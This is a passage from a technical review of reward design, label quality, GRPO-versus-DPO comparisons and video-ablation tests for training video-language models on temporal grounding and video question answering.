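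For two spans of equal length, $W$ is the shift between them. The near miss in the example is 11 seconds off and gets a reward of $e^{-1.1} \approx 0.33$, while the distant prediction is 60 seconds off and gets $e^{-6} \approx 0.002$. Zhu and colleagues added this reward to IoU and found that it restored a usable difference in 75.8 percent of the groups in which every IoU was zero.

The Wasserstein reward also handles events that happen several times. MUSEG, an earlier method for several segments, pairs predicted and true segments one to one in order of their start times, then scores each pair with a version of IoU that also gives graded scores to segments that don't overlap. This pairing makes the score depend on how an answer divides the time into segments. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two answers that cover exactly the same seconds score 1.0 and 0.32. The Wasserstein reward merges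 the segments before scoring, so the division has no effect.

In training runs with a 4B model, mean IoU averaged over seven benchmarks was 47.0 percent with the IoU reward alone, 47.1 with MUSEG's reward added, and 47.7 with the Wasserstein reward added. The Wasserstein reward's advantage over MUSEG's was larger on the two benchmarks with many multi-segment queries, at 1.4 and 1.0 points. Restoring a signal in three-quarters of the silent groups therefore raised the overall average by less than a point. The gain may be small because groups that miss completely are rare after SFT, or because they contain events that the model can't find with any reward.

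Two predictions can also overlap the event equally well in different places. If the true span is 20 to 40 seconds, 20 to 30 and 30 to 40 both have an IoU of 0.5. *Beyond Scalar IoU* (Cho, Jhoo and Kim, 2026) introduces SUTURE, a method that tells such cases apart by scoring the whole group of predictions together. It gives more credit for correct seconds that few of the other predictions cover.

1. For each moment $t$ of the true span, compute $C(t)$, the share of the group's predictions that cover it.
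2. Set $\phi(t) = 1 - 2C(t)$ for moments that at least one prediction covers, and 0 for the rest. The rarer the coverage, the higher the value.
3. Compute the average IoU between pairs of predictions. One minus that average is the group's disagreement, and the strength $a$ is the disagreement or 0.3, whichever is larger.
4. Give each moment the weight $1 + a\,\phi(t)$, rescaled so that the weights average 1 over the true span.
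5. Score each prediction as in IoU, but add up the weights of the correct seconds instead of counting them equally.

Suppose the true span is 20 to 40, seven of eight predictions are 20 to 30, and one is 30 to 40. Under plain IoU, all eight receive a reward of 0.5, so the group contributes no learning signal. Under SUTURE, $C$ is 7/8 in the first half of the span and 1/8 in the second. The disagreement is 0.25, so the strength is 0.3 and the weights are 0.775 and 1.225. The seven common predictions each receive 0.39, and the rare one receives 0.61. After GRPO's normalization, the rare prediction has an advantage of +2.65 and the others have -0.38 each. An exact match would still receive the maximum reward of 1.

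The example also shows a risk. The rare prediction is no more accurate than the others, yet it gets as large an advantage as a lone correct answer among seven wrong ones. If the second half of the label is a mistake, good predictions would seldom cover it, so SUTURE would push the model towards the mistake.

Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Time-R1's 2,500 examples. Mean IoU, averaged over Charades-STA and QVHighlights (a set of vlog and news videos), was 54.8 percent with plain IoU as the reward and 59.2 percent with SUTURE. Holding the strength fixed gave 56.1 to 57.5 percent. These figures come from single runs, and results can vary a lot between runs. Over three repetitions on QVHighlights, SUTURE averaged 61.4 percent with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, while TaRO, a competing method, averaged 56.5 percent with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. SUTURE's lead over TaRO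 on Charades-STA was only 1.3 points.

Dividing by the standard deviation creates the opposite problem by making updates equally large whether rewards differ a little or a lot. If four predictions have an IoU of 0.50 and four have 0.52, GRPO gives them advantages of -1 and +1, the same as if four had missed the span entirely and four had matched it exactly. Zhu and colleagues subtract the group mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, so small differences in overlap have little effect on the update.

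### Errors in the time labels

All of these rewards treat the labelled span as correct. If an event lasts from 8 to 16 seconds but the label says 5 to 10, a perfect prediction earns an IoU of only 0.18, and training favours predictions closer to the wrong span.

*TimeLens* (2025), from Nanjing University, Tencent and Shanghai AI Lab, examines how common such errors are in three standard test sets: Charades-STA, ActivityNet Captions and QVHighlights. Annotators watched each video without seeing the original span and noted whether the described event happened once, several times or never, or said they couldn't tell. The same annotator then corrected the description or picked a new event, and marked the start and end. A second annotator checked every item, and batches with too many errors went back for another round.

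In Charades-STA, 20.6 percent of the samples broke the rule that each query in a video must be unique, usually because two nearly identical sentences described the same event. These repeats count one event twice in the score. The time span was inaccurate in 34.9 percent of the samples. Other queries described events that never happened or happened more than once, and some revealed where in the video the event occurs, as "ending credits" does. The audit found even higher error rates in a sample of common training data.

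The corrected test sets produce a very different ranking. The table gives mean IoU in percent.

| Model | Charades-STA, original | Charades-STA, corrected | ActivityNet, original | ActivityNet, corrected | QVHighlights, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 34.6 | 52.8 | – | 58.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5 | 28.4 | 40.5 | – | 42.9 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.6 | 39.3 | 26.4 | 31.4 | 31.6 |
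| VideoChat-R1 | 60.8 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 25.0 | 21.5 |
| Time-R1 | 58.1 | 36.6 | 40.5 | 33.1 | 49.2 |
| TimeLens-7B | 42.3 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 46.2 | 56.0 |

VideoChat-R1 led Gemini-2.5-Pro by 26 points on the original Charades-STA but trails it by 19 on the corrected version. It also scores below Qwen2.5-VL, the model it was meant to improve, on all three corrected sets. Time-R1 does better on these sets, scoring 2.7 points below Qwen2.5-VL on Charades-STA but 1.7 above it on ActivityNet and 17.6 above it on QVHighlights.

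*TimeLens* attributes VideoChat-R1's weak results to single-domain training data and a lack of difficulty sampling and early stopping. It attributes Time-R1's weak results to noisy training labels, which matter most on the short clips of Charades-STA, where a good score requires precise boundaries. Another likely cause is that a model trained on labels in the original style learns how loosely the annotators drew boundaries, which does not help on corrected labels.

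Several details complicate the comparison. The original-benchmark scores for VideoChat-R1 and Time-R1 come from their own papers, which used different settings. The settings can't explain most of VideoChat-R1's fall, because it still scored 54.9 percent when Liu and colleagues re-tested it on the original labels. Annotators also rewrote 6,463 of the 9,404 queries in the corrected sets, so the new tests differ in their queries as well as their time labels. The paper also lists the same twelve scores for Time-R1 and for a version of its own model that encodes time in position numbers. Either the second entry reuses Time-R1's scores or one of the entries is a copying error, so Time-R1's place in the ranking needs confirmation.

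The original labels can also mislead in the other direction. TimeLens-7B, the paper's own model, also starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its mean IoU is 1.3 points below the base model's on the original Charades-STA but 9.5 points above it on the corrected version. A developer who used only the original test would have discarded the model. TimeLens-7B also leads on VUE-TR, a separate set with human labels, where it scores 45.1 percent against 36.0 for the base model and 41.6 for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

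Better training labels account for much of this gain. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote about 100,000 new queries and spans for 20,000 videos from existing datasets. Training on these instead of the original labels, with the same reinforcement learning recipe, raised mean IoU on the three corrected sets from 35.6, 31.3 and 44.6 percent to 48.3, 43.1 and 56.7 percent. That increase of about 12 points on each set is far larger than any achieved by changing the reward.

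Zhu and colleagues obtained a similar result with stricter filtering for TimeLens2. Two models located each event independently, and the pipeline kept an example only if their answers had an IoU above 0.9. A second filter checked that the clip matched the sentence. Together the filters cut 735,400 examples to 93,200, and the average mean IoU after SFT rose from 42.0 to 44.1 percent. A larger model then rechecked the three seconds on either side of each boundary, which raised the average to 45.8 percent without adding examples.

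### Reinforcement learning against supervised training

Using corrected labels, *TimeLens* also compares training methods more fairly than the Time-R1 experiments could. The paper points out that comparing methods on an equal number of examples favours reinforcement learning, which spends much more time on each one. The table gives mean IoU in percent on the corrected sets, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the base model. A training time of 1.0 is about four hours on eight GPUs, including the time to select examples.

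| Training | Time | Charades-STA | ActivityNet | QVHighlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 32,000 examples | 1.0 | 47.4 | 39.9 | 52.0 |
| SFT, 100,000 examples | 2.4 | 48.6 | 39.7 | 49.0 |
| RLVR with a reasoning trace | 1.9 | 42.7 | 41.2 | 57.8 |
| RLVR without a trace | 1.0 | 48.3 | 43.1 | 56.7 |
| SFT, then RLVR without a trace | 2.9 | 50.1 | 42.7 | 55.9 |

With the same training time, RLVR without a reasoning trace beat SFT by 0.9, 3.2 and 4.7 points. Tripling the SFT data didn't close the gap and made results on QVHighlights worse. Running SFT before RLVR nearly tripled the training time but barely changed the average. These results are good evidence that the overlap reward helps. The average lead of about 3 points is close to Time-R1's lead over SFT with LoRA.

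The reasoning trace lowered mean IoU by 5.6 points on Charades-STA and 1.9 on ActivityNet, but raised it by 1.1 on QVHighlights. During training, the traces grew shorter until they contained little more than simple descriptions. *TimeLens* concludes that finding an event depends mostly on perception. The way GRPO assigns credit may also contribute. With a trace, the advantage applies to every word of the reasoning, not just the few tokens that state the times.

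Time-R1's ablation is weak evidence for the opposite. Training with a reasoning trace raised its mean IoU on TVGBench by about a point, from 27.7 to 28.6 percent with the drift penalty and from 28.1 to 29.1 without it. But Wang and colleagues note that the highest-scoring model, trained with a trace and no penalty, often skipped the reasoning.

In the *TimeLens* runs, accuracy peaked when the reward stopped rising and declined with further training, so training of the final Qwen2.5-VL model stopped after about 310 steps and 2,500 examples. Accuracy also improved with harder training examples, up to the point where the base model's average IoU on them fell to about 0.25, close to the 0.3 that worked best for Time-R1.

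How the model receives the time matters as much as the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning, because a reward for overlap can't make up for uncertainty about when a frame occurred. With the same training, writing the time in seconds before each frame gave a mean IoU of 48.3, 43.1 and 56.7 percent on the three sets, while listing all the times once in the prompt gave 45.8, 35.2 and 42.8 percent.

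Reinforcement learning helps less when the starting model has already been trained with it. Applying the reinforcement learning stage of the *TimeLens* recipe directly to Qwen3-VL-8B brought no improvement, probably because Qwen3-VL had already been through large-scale reinforcement learning that included temporal grounding, so its sampled answers were too alike to produce useful advantages. Adding a short SFT stage first restored enough variety, and the resulting model scored about 6 to 7 points higher than Qwen3-VL on each corrected set.

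In *TimeLens2*, which also builds on Qwen3-VL, SFT on carefully filtered labels accounted for nine-tenths of the 4B model's gain. SFT raised the model's average mean IoU over seven benchmarks from 34.7 to 46.4 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 47.7. With IoU as the only reward, reinforcement learning lowered the score on QVHighlights from 69.2 to 67.2 percent, and adding a Wasserstein reward brought it back to 69.3. The finished 4B model outperforms Qwen3.5-397B, an open model about a hundred times its size, on all seven benchmarks.

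Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Video-OPD*, replace the overlap reward altogether. They argue that a single score for a whole answer carries too little information, and that generating a group of answers for every long video costs too much. In their method, the model being trained writes one answer, and a stronger model, the teacher, rates each token of it. The reward for token $a_t$ is

$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{tea}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

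where $\pi_{\text{tea}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the probabilities under the teacher and the model in training, and $s_t$ stands for the video, the query and the answer so far. The reward is negative when the teacher finds the token less likely than the model does. As in GRPO, the model learns from its own answers, but every token gets its own score and one answer per query is enough.

Training on a teacher model's probabilities avoids part of the trouble with imitating timestamps. A stored label credits only its exact digits, but a teacher can give a fair probability to both 1.9 and 2 seconds when either could be the start of an event. On the three corrected test sets, Li and colleagues report an average improvement of more than 17 percent, compared with about 12 percent for GRPO, using less compute.

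The method needs a teacher that is already good at the task, and its reward is no longer verifiable, because a confident error by the teacher earns the same credit as a correct judgment. Li and colleagues reduce that risk by checking the teacher against the stored spans. They prioritize training examples where the teacher's prediction is reliable and the two models disagree most.

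## Experiments that compare the two signals directly

The experiments on temporal grounding compare reinforcement learning with SFT, as do most papers on video reasoning. The models listed in Tang and colleagues' survey are usually trained with SFT followed by GRPO. *FrameGRPO* (2026) uses typical baselines: the original model, SFT on the same data, and standard GRPO. Papers that train on preference pairs often leave out GRPO. *POVQA* (2025), for example, compares SFT with DPO on video questions and finds that DPO improves the written rationales more than the exact answers.

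SFT is also an unreliable baseline, since beating it means little when it makes the model worse. In *FrameGRPO*, SFT often left the model worse than before training. In *Towards Temporal Compositional Reasoning in Long-Form Sports Videos* (2026), a model scored below its starting point after SFT and frequently repeated itself, while plain GRPO brought a small gain.

*What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) found the opposite order, with three runs of each method. Accuracy on new CLEVRER questions was 60.7 percent before training, 67.4 after GRPO and 71.3 after SFT. The 3.9-point gap had a 97.5 percent confidence interval of 0.5 to 7.4. GRPO also trailed SFT by 7.9 points on NExT-QA and 4.1 on MVBench, but the scoring program could not read an answer in about 10 and 5 percent of GRPO's responses, respectively. On questions where both models gave readable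 answers, neither had a clear lead.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison of DPO and GRPO should train both from the same starting model and on the same questions. *Fact-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a video misinformation detector with SFT, then DPO, then GRPO, but uses different data for the DPO and GRPO stages. Removing DPO lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on one test set and 0.8 on another. Removing GRPO lowered it by 3.7 and 1.4. The DPO stage used 5,000 pairs with human labels, while the GRPO stage used 15,000 new examples plus 5,000 from two auxiliary tasks, so GRPO's larger contribution could come from having four times as much data.

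Two methods trained on the same amount of data can use different amounts of compute. *VerIPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses both methods on video and reports that its DPO stage runs seven times as fast as GRPO. That figure doesn't settle how to count the compute used to make the pairs. *Aletheia* (2026), which trains text models to judge computer code, includes it in DPO's total. On smaller models, DPO then uses more compute than a version of GRPO that samples a large batch of answers and makes several updates from it. The number of sampled answers per question also needs to match, because a DPO pipeline that samples eight answers can pick a more informative pair than one that samples two.

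Tuning effort is harder to equalize. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) uses the same settings for models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and acknowledges that they may not suit every size. Identical settings can also favour one method, because a learning rate that works for GRPO may be too high or too low for DPO. Giving each method the same number of trial configurations is fairer. Several runs of each chosen configuration are then needed to estimate how much results vary by chance.

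### Plain GRPO, Video-R1 and TPO from one checkpoint

*Behavior Pack Optimization for Video MLLM Post-Training* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) meets most of these requirements. It compares plain GRPO, Video-R1 and TPO, all trained from the same SFT checkpoint of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the same training data, four sampled answers per question and the same budget for tuning. Training compute differed by at most 5 percent. The three methods are baselines for the paper's own method, which scores a model's answers to several altered versions of a clip together.

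The paper's reference list confirms that "TPO" is Temporal Preference Optimization, the method that ranks answers by which frames the model was shown. The re-implementation still trains with DPO on answers to original and altered clips, but the verifier that scores answers for GRPO now determines which answer is preferred. The verifier checks answers to closed questions for an exact match with the stored answer and uses a language model to judge free-form ones. The TPO runs therefore test preference pairs built largely from checkable answers.

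The Video-R1 runs also simplify the original method. They keep the shuffled frames, but the only reward they keep is the one for a correct answer. If the re-implementation did keep the frame-order bonus, GRPO's normalization may have cancelled most of it.

The table gives results on TempCompass, MVBench and NExT-QA combined. The ± figures are standard deviations over five runs.

| Training | Macro accuracy, % | Temporal-hard accuracy, % | Key-sensitivity, % | Abstention F1 |
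|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 48.2 | 12.4 | 0.31 |
| SFT only | 58.1 | 50.6 | 13.1 | 0.34 |
| SFT, then plain GRPO | 62.7 ± 0.8 | 53.4 ± 1.1 | 31.5 ± 1.4 | 0.47 ± 0.02 |
| SFT, then Video-R1 | 63.4 ± 0.7 | 54.8 ± 1.0 | 35.2 ± 1.3 | 0.49 ± 0.02 |
| SFT, then TPO | 63.1 ± 0.9 | 54.2 ± 1.2 | 33.8 ± 1.5 | 0.51 ± 0.02 |

Temporal-hard accuracy is measured on a subset of difficult questions about time. Key-sensitivity measures how much a model relies on evidence. It is the percentage by which accuracy falls when the object the question asks about is masked. Abstention F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a model reports insufficient evidence on most of the questions that lack it and few others.

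All three methods improved macro accuracy over SFT by about 5 points, and the differences between them are too small to support a ranking. TPO's lead over plain GRPO is 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 0.5 and a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly -0.8 to +1.6, so the true difference could favour either method. If the true difference were 0.4 points, an experiment would need about 70 runs of each method for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

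Errors in re-implementation could easily be larger than that. Kang and colleagues' versions of Video-R1 and TPO scored 1.3 and 1.2 points below the published results, respectively.

Plain GRPO does worse than Video-R1 and TPO on key-sensitivity and abstention, by more than chance would usually produce. But Video-R1 and TPO both use altered clips in training and plain GRPO doesn't, which is a likelier explanation than the choice between rewards and pairs. On all four measures, the difference between Video-R1 and TPO is at most twice its standard error.

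### Detecting AI-generated video

In *VidGuard-R1*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) also trained DPO and GRPO versions from the same checkpoint, to tell real videos from generated ones. With earlier datasets, a model could succeed by noticing that the fakes were shorter or had a different resolution. To prevent this, they generated each fake from the first frame and a caption of a real video, then gave all videos the same length, frame rate and resolution.

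SFT on 30,000 videos trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to imitate reasoning traces from a 72B model that had been given the correct label. DPO and GRPO then each used the same 100,000 additional videos. For a real video, DPO's preferred answer was a trace arguing that the video was real, and the rejected answer was the trace written for its fake counterpart. GRPO sampled eight answers per video and rewarded those that gave the correct label.

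The table lists accuracy on fake videos from two generators, CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo, and the scores from 1 to 10 that GPT-4.1 mini gave the explanations.

| Training | Accuracy, CogVideoX, % | Accuracy, HunyuanVideo, % | Explanation, CogVideoX | Explanation, HunyuanVideo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 52.8 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| SFT | 66.2 | 63.2 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 79.1 | 80.9 | 8.1 | 7.2 |
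| SFT, then GRPO | 81.3 | 81.9 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO with a bonus for spotting temporal artifacts | 82.2 | 83.7 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO with credit for estimating generation quality | 84.3 | 86.2 | 8.5 | 8.3 |

GRPO scores 2.2 points higher than DPO on one generator and 1.0 point higher on the other. DPO alone achieves 86 and 95 percent, respectively, of GRPO's improvement over SFT. The paper reports no repeated runs, and GRPO's explanation scores are clearly higher than DPO's on only one generator.

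Park and colleagues argue that fixed pairs limit DPO, but their experiment can't isolate that cause because the DPO and GRPO versions differ in several ways. DPO learned from another model's traces, while GRPO learned from its own answers. GRPO also had to generate eight answers per video, so it probably used more compute. The last version in the table gained more over plain GRPO than plain GRPO gained over DPO, but it also trained on extra fakes of graded quality, so some of that gain may come from the data.

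### Evidence from images

Song, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, compare each method with SFT on images. For DPO, they used 20,000 preference pairs and trained the SFT version on the preferred answers alone. In one configuration, DPO beat SFT by 4.2 points on reading text and charts, 2.4 points on questions that depend heavily on vision, and about 0.3 points on questions that mostly test knowledge. DPO with 3,000 pairs scored 60.4 percent, compared with 59.5 percent for SFT with 40,000 examples.

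A separate experiment trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 1,500 steps with GRPO or SFT. GRPO averaged 65.9 percent and SFT 62.8 percent, and the largest gain was again on text and charts, at 4.3 points. The DPO experiments used other base models, so comparing the two methods' leads over SFT doesn't show whether DPO or GRPO is better. Song and colleagues also note that SFT received less information than DPO because it had no rejected answers.

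They trace part of the benefit to the vision encoder. They detached the encoder from the language model and tested how well ImageNet photographs could be classified from its output. Encoders trained with DPO or GRPO scored nearly 2 points higher than those trained with SFT. They suggest that contrasting two answers directs the update towards the parts of the picture on which the answers differ.

This may help a video model recognize what is in each frame, but the tests don't cover the order or timing of events. The mechanism also requires training to update the encoder. Kang and colleagues froze the encoder during reinforcement learning, and Li and colleagues froze it in the DPO stage of VerIPO, so a better encoder can't explain their gains from those stages.

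### The checkable reward and fresh sampling

In both video comparisons of DPO with GRPO, the preference labels came wholly or largely from the same stored answers as the reward. The experiments therefore compare two ways of using a known answer. They can't measure what a known answer adds over a judge's opinion, because neither experiment trained a model on pairs that a judge had labelled without access to the known answer.

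The effect of fresh sampling is easier to isolate. In the DeepVideo-R1 experiments, fresh answers closed a quarter to a half of DPO's gap to GRPO, depending on the test set. The rest of the gap could come from comparing eight answers instead of two, from tuning or from chance.

Fresh sampling mattered more in experiments on text. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) tested DPO with fixed pairs, DPO with fresh pairs, and GRPO. On tasks with checkable answers, DPO with fresh pairs scored slightly above GRPO, and both did much better than DPO with fixed pairs. The order was the same on tasks without checkable answers, so much of GRPO's gain over DPO with fixed pairs may not depend on a checkable reward.

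The benefit varies with the task and the model's size. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that DPO on the model's own answers raised its win rate by 5.7 points in mathematics and 7.0 in coding, but lowered it by 2.9 in creative writing and 3.3 in personal recommendations. In *Aletheia*, GRPO's lead over DPO with fixed pairs shrank from 23.3 points in a 1.5B model to 6.7 in a 14B one, so results at one model size may be a poor guide to results at another.

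Answers can also be somewhat out of date without doing harm, so refreshing them occasionally may be enough. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues, 2025) kept the checkable reward but trained with GRPO on answers from earlier versions of the model, which worked as well as using current answers, or better. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, semi-online DPO also did far better than DPO with fixed pairs.

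*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) keeps the check but removes most of the fresh sampling. In its rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a text model answers a set of mathematics prompts once and then trains by SFT on its own correct answers. Average accuracy over eight sampled answers rose from 42.5 percent to between 51.2 and 54.4 percent, while GRPO on the same prompts reached 70.1 to 77.1 percent. Using the check once as a filter gave less than half of GRPO's gain. The rest came from some mix of repeated sampling and learning from wrong answers, which the filter discards.

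Video-OPD beat GRPO on temporal grounding with fresh sampling but no overlap reward. However, Li and colleagues' default teacher was a 32B model trained with GRPO on checkable rewards, so those rewards still shaped the result indirectly.

Fresh sampling can also be a disadvantage, because a model can't learn from answers it never samples. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) trained text models to follow a supplied passage when it contradicts what they remember. DPO produced the largest gains in every comparison, and GRPO produced only small ones. The paper limits this finding to cases where the starting model rarely gives the passage's answer. A video model that almost always answers some type of question from prior knowledge would have the same problem, so preference pairs that supply the answer visible in the frames might teach it more than GRPO.

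## Tests that remove or alter the video

Removing or altering the video tests whether a model uses it or answers from prior knowledge, which benchmark accuracy alone can't show. The simplest test withholds the video and measures how much accuracy remains. Other tests keep the video but shuffle its frames, cut out the key moment or hide the relevant object. Researchers have used these tests to check benchmarks, and more recently to filter training data and design rewards.

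### Answering from the question alone

In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang and colleagues gave 17 models only the questions and answer options from Video-MME, VideoMMMU and the multiple-choice part of MMVU. On Video-MME, GPT-5 answered 48.2 percent correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 58.2 percent, against 25 percent for random guessing. Models that can't process images did nearly as well. OpenAI's text model GPT-OSS-120B scored 45.0 percent, higher than the 39.9 percent that Video-LLaVA, an older model, scored with the video.

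The Video-MME paper had reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored under 15 percent without the video, well below chance, probably because the model often refused to answer. When Zhang and colleagues told it to make its best guess, it scored 41.4 percent.

They found four common kinds of cue, which they illustrate with questions from Video-R1's training data:

- Wording: if the question is how a cookie changes after being decorated, the word "decorated" points to the option that it becomes more colourful.
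- Outside knowledge: a person climbing down a cliff most likely relies on a rope for support.
- Elimination: if someone is pouring cooking oil, the sink, the floor and the counter are all unlikely targets, which leaves the wok.
- Imagined content: asked what a cat is doing, a model makes up a typical scene of a cat grooming itself, which happens to match the clip.

Outside knowledge is the most common kind in VideoMMMU and MMVU. This is partly to be expected of benchmarks on expert subjects, but it means that a high score on them can reflect knowledge the model had before it received the video.

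### Correcting for luck

These scores overstate how many questions the text gives away, because a model also gets some of the others right by guessing. Suppose a share $g$ of four-option questions is truly answerable from the text, and the model guesses at random on the rest. Its score is then

$$s = g + \frac{1-g}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

Corrected for guessing, GPT-5's score of 48.2 percent implies that about 31 percent of Video-MME is answerable from the text. The correction is smaller on the other two benchmarks because their questions have more options, which makes a correct guess less likely. The table gives each score without video, then the corrected share, both in percent.

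| Model | Video-MME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 → 0 | 9.8 → 0 | 19.8 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39.2 → 19 | 29.8 → 22 | 48.6 → 36 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.0 → 27 | 37.9 → 31 | 53.3 → 42 |
| GPT-5 | 48.2 → 31 | 41.0 → 35 | 57.1 → 47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2 → 44 | 61.1 → 57 | 63.4 → 54 |

The corrected shares are still large, and they grow with the model's ability. They are also averages, so a question whose wording rules out two of four options, for example, counts as a third of an answerable question.

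The training data need a similar correction for guessing. GPT-5-mini answered 81,361 of Video-R1's 263,071 items correctly without any pictures, or 30.9 percent. A random guess is right a quarter of the time on a four-option question but almost never when the answer is a number or a sentence. The share of items truly answerable from the text would therefore be about 8 percent if every item had four options, and close to 31 percent if none had options. The data mix these formats, so the true share is probably in between.

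Zhang and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer each question ten times without seeing the image or video. It was right at least once on 74.5 percent of the video questions and 33.4 percent of the image questions. One right answer in ten means little on a multiple-choice question, since ten random guesses among four options include a right one 94 percent of the time. The model was right all ten times on 7.1 percent of the video questions and 1.0 percent of the image questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that video questions are easier to answer blind because language models wrote many of them. The difference could also arise because more of the video questions are multiple-choice.

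### Training on the questions that remain

VidGround, a method from Zhang and colleagues, drops every item that GPT-5-mini answered without pictures and keeps the other 181,710. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these with GRPO for 700 steps, using 16 frames per video and Video-R1's frame-order bonus. The table gives average percent accuracy on the three benchmarks.

| Model | 16 frames | 32 frames | 64 frames |
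|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.6 | 56.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after SFT | 50.9 | 53.2 | 55.1 |
| Video-R1 | 52.0 | 53.9 | 53.3 |
| TW-GRPO | 56.2 | 57.4 | 58.4 |
| Video-RTS | 55.9 | 58.0 | 57.7 |
| VidGround | 56.8 | 58.5 | 59.5 |

The paper reports that filtering improves accuracy by up to 6.2 points over training on the full dataset. The full-data model in that comparison is Video-R1, which VidGround beats by 6.2 points at 64 frames. Video-R1 also had an SFT stage on reasoning traces, which VidGround skipped. The SFT model in the table scores below the base model at every frame count, so SFT could explain much of the gap.

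Video-R1 also scored lower in this test than in its developers' paper (Feng and colleagues). Two-thirds of the 6.2 points come from MMVU, where Video-R1 scored 54.5 percent at 16 frames in this test and 64.2 percent in that paper. The paper's 16-frame scores on the three benchmarks average 57.1 percent, slightly above VidGround's 56.8. Test settings differ between the papers, so the averages don't show that Video-R1 is the better model, but they leave the benefit of filtering uncertain.

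TW-GRPO and Video-RTS are better comparisons, since neither had an SFT stage on Video-R1's traces. VidGround beats them by 0.5 to 1.8 points, though they also trained on different data. A proper test would apply VidGround's recipe to the full set and to a random subset of 181,710 items. The random subset matters because the filter also changes the mix of question formats. It discards about a quarter of the four-option questions that need the video, but hardly any numerical ones, because four-option questions are easier to answer with a lucky guess.

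If filtering mainly taught the model to use the video, the gain should be largest on questions that need it. On the benchmark questions that GPT-5-mini couldn't answer without the video, VidGround gained 2.3, 3.2 and 1.6 points over the base model at the three frame counts. On the full benchmarks it gained 2.2, 2.4 and 2.3 points, which is about the same on average.

Stricter filtering didn't clearly help either. A filter that combined three models' answers and kept 160,837 items raised the average by 0.2 to 0.4 points over VidGround, while one that kept 147,850 lowered it by 0.3 to 1.1 points.

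### What a filter leaves behind

A filter removes only the questions that some current model can already answer from the text. The remaining questions may still contain patterns that a model can learn during training. In *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) tested this on Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips labelled with action templates such as "moving X left". The wrong options were templates with the same objects but different events.

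Their filter is less likely than VidGround's to remove a question because of a lucky guess. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B each question three times without the video, with the options in a new order each time, and removed the question only if all three answers were right. With four options, a model guessing at random would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting all three right.

They then trained the model by SFT on the remaining 57,000 items. On new clips from the same collection, accuracy rose from 49.1 to 89.6 percent with the video and from 19.3 to 49.8 percent without it. On Perception Test, whose questions have a different style, accuracy stayed at 61.1 percent with the video but rose from 21.3 to 38.3 percent without it. The model had learned to rely more on the text, which did not improve its Perception Test accuracy when it had the video. The effect appeared with only 1,000 training items and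 in all seven models they tried.

These runs used SFT. Models may learn new patterns more slowly with GRPO, because it reinforces only answers that the model samples, but the effect of even a weak wording cue can add up over many questions. Zhang and colleagues don't report how VidGround's accuracy without the video changed during training, which would show whether this happened.

Shin and colleagues propose a remedy, VETO, that acts on the training updates instead of the data. They run a few hundred questions through the base model without the video and record the inputs to each layer. For each layer, they find the main directions of those inputs, enough to account for 95 percent of their total squared size. If the columns of $U$ are these directions and $\Delta W$ is the change that training has made to the layer's weights, VETO replaces it after every step with

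$$\Delta W \left( I - U U^{\top} \right)$$

The product is zero for any input within those directions, so the layer responds to it exactly as it did before training. VETO kept nearly all of SFT's gain on Something-Something v2 but raised accuracy without the video much less. It also improved accuracy on Perception Test, where SFT did not.

VETO can block a new wording cue even if no one has identified it. It doesn't change what the base model already infers from text, so the climber's rope remains as easy to guess as before. It may also block useful new ways of reading a question. Shin and colleagues tested it with SFT, not reinforcement learning.

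### Shuffling, cutting and masking

*Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks with recent models. On 35 of them, models given no frames came within five points of Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy with 32 frames, and on 17 of those 35, the answer options alone were enough. The share of benchmarks on which models came this close without frames rose from 19 percent of those released through 2024 to 34 percent of those from 2025 and 2026. The increase may be because language models now write or edit many of the questions.

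Shuffling the frames tests whether a model uses their order. On the 51 benchmarks where Song and colleagues ran this test, the model kept a median of 96 percent of its accuracy when the frames were shuffled, and 78 percent when it saw only a tenth of the video. Lucky guesses inflate these figures too. For a model with 60 percent accuracy on four-option questions, where guessing would score 25 percent, these drops amount to losing 7 and 38 percent of its margin over chance.

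An unchanged score after shuffling isn't always a fault, because some questions, such as what colour a car is, don't depend on the order of the frames. But seven benchmarks were presented as tests of temporal reasoning and couldn't be solved by models without video, from a single frame or from captions. On six of those seven, shuffling the frames cut accuracy by at least a quarter.

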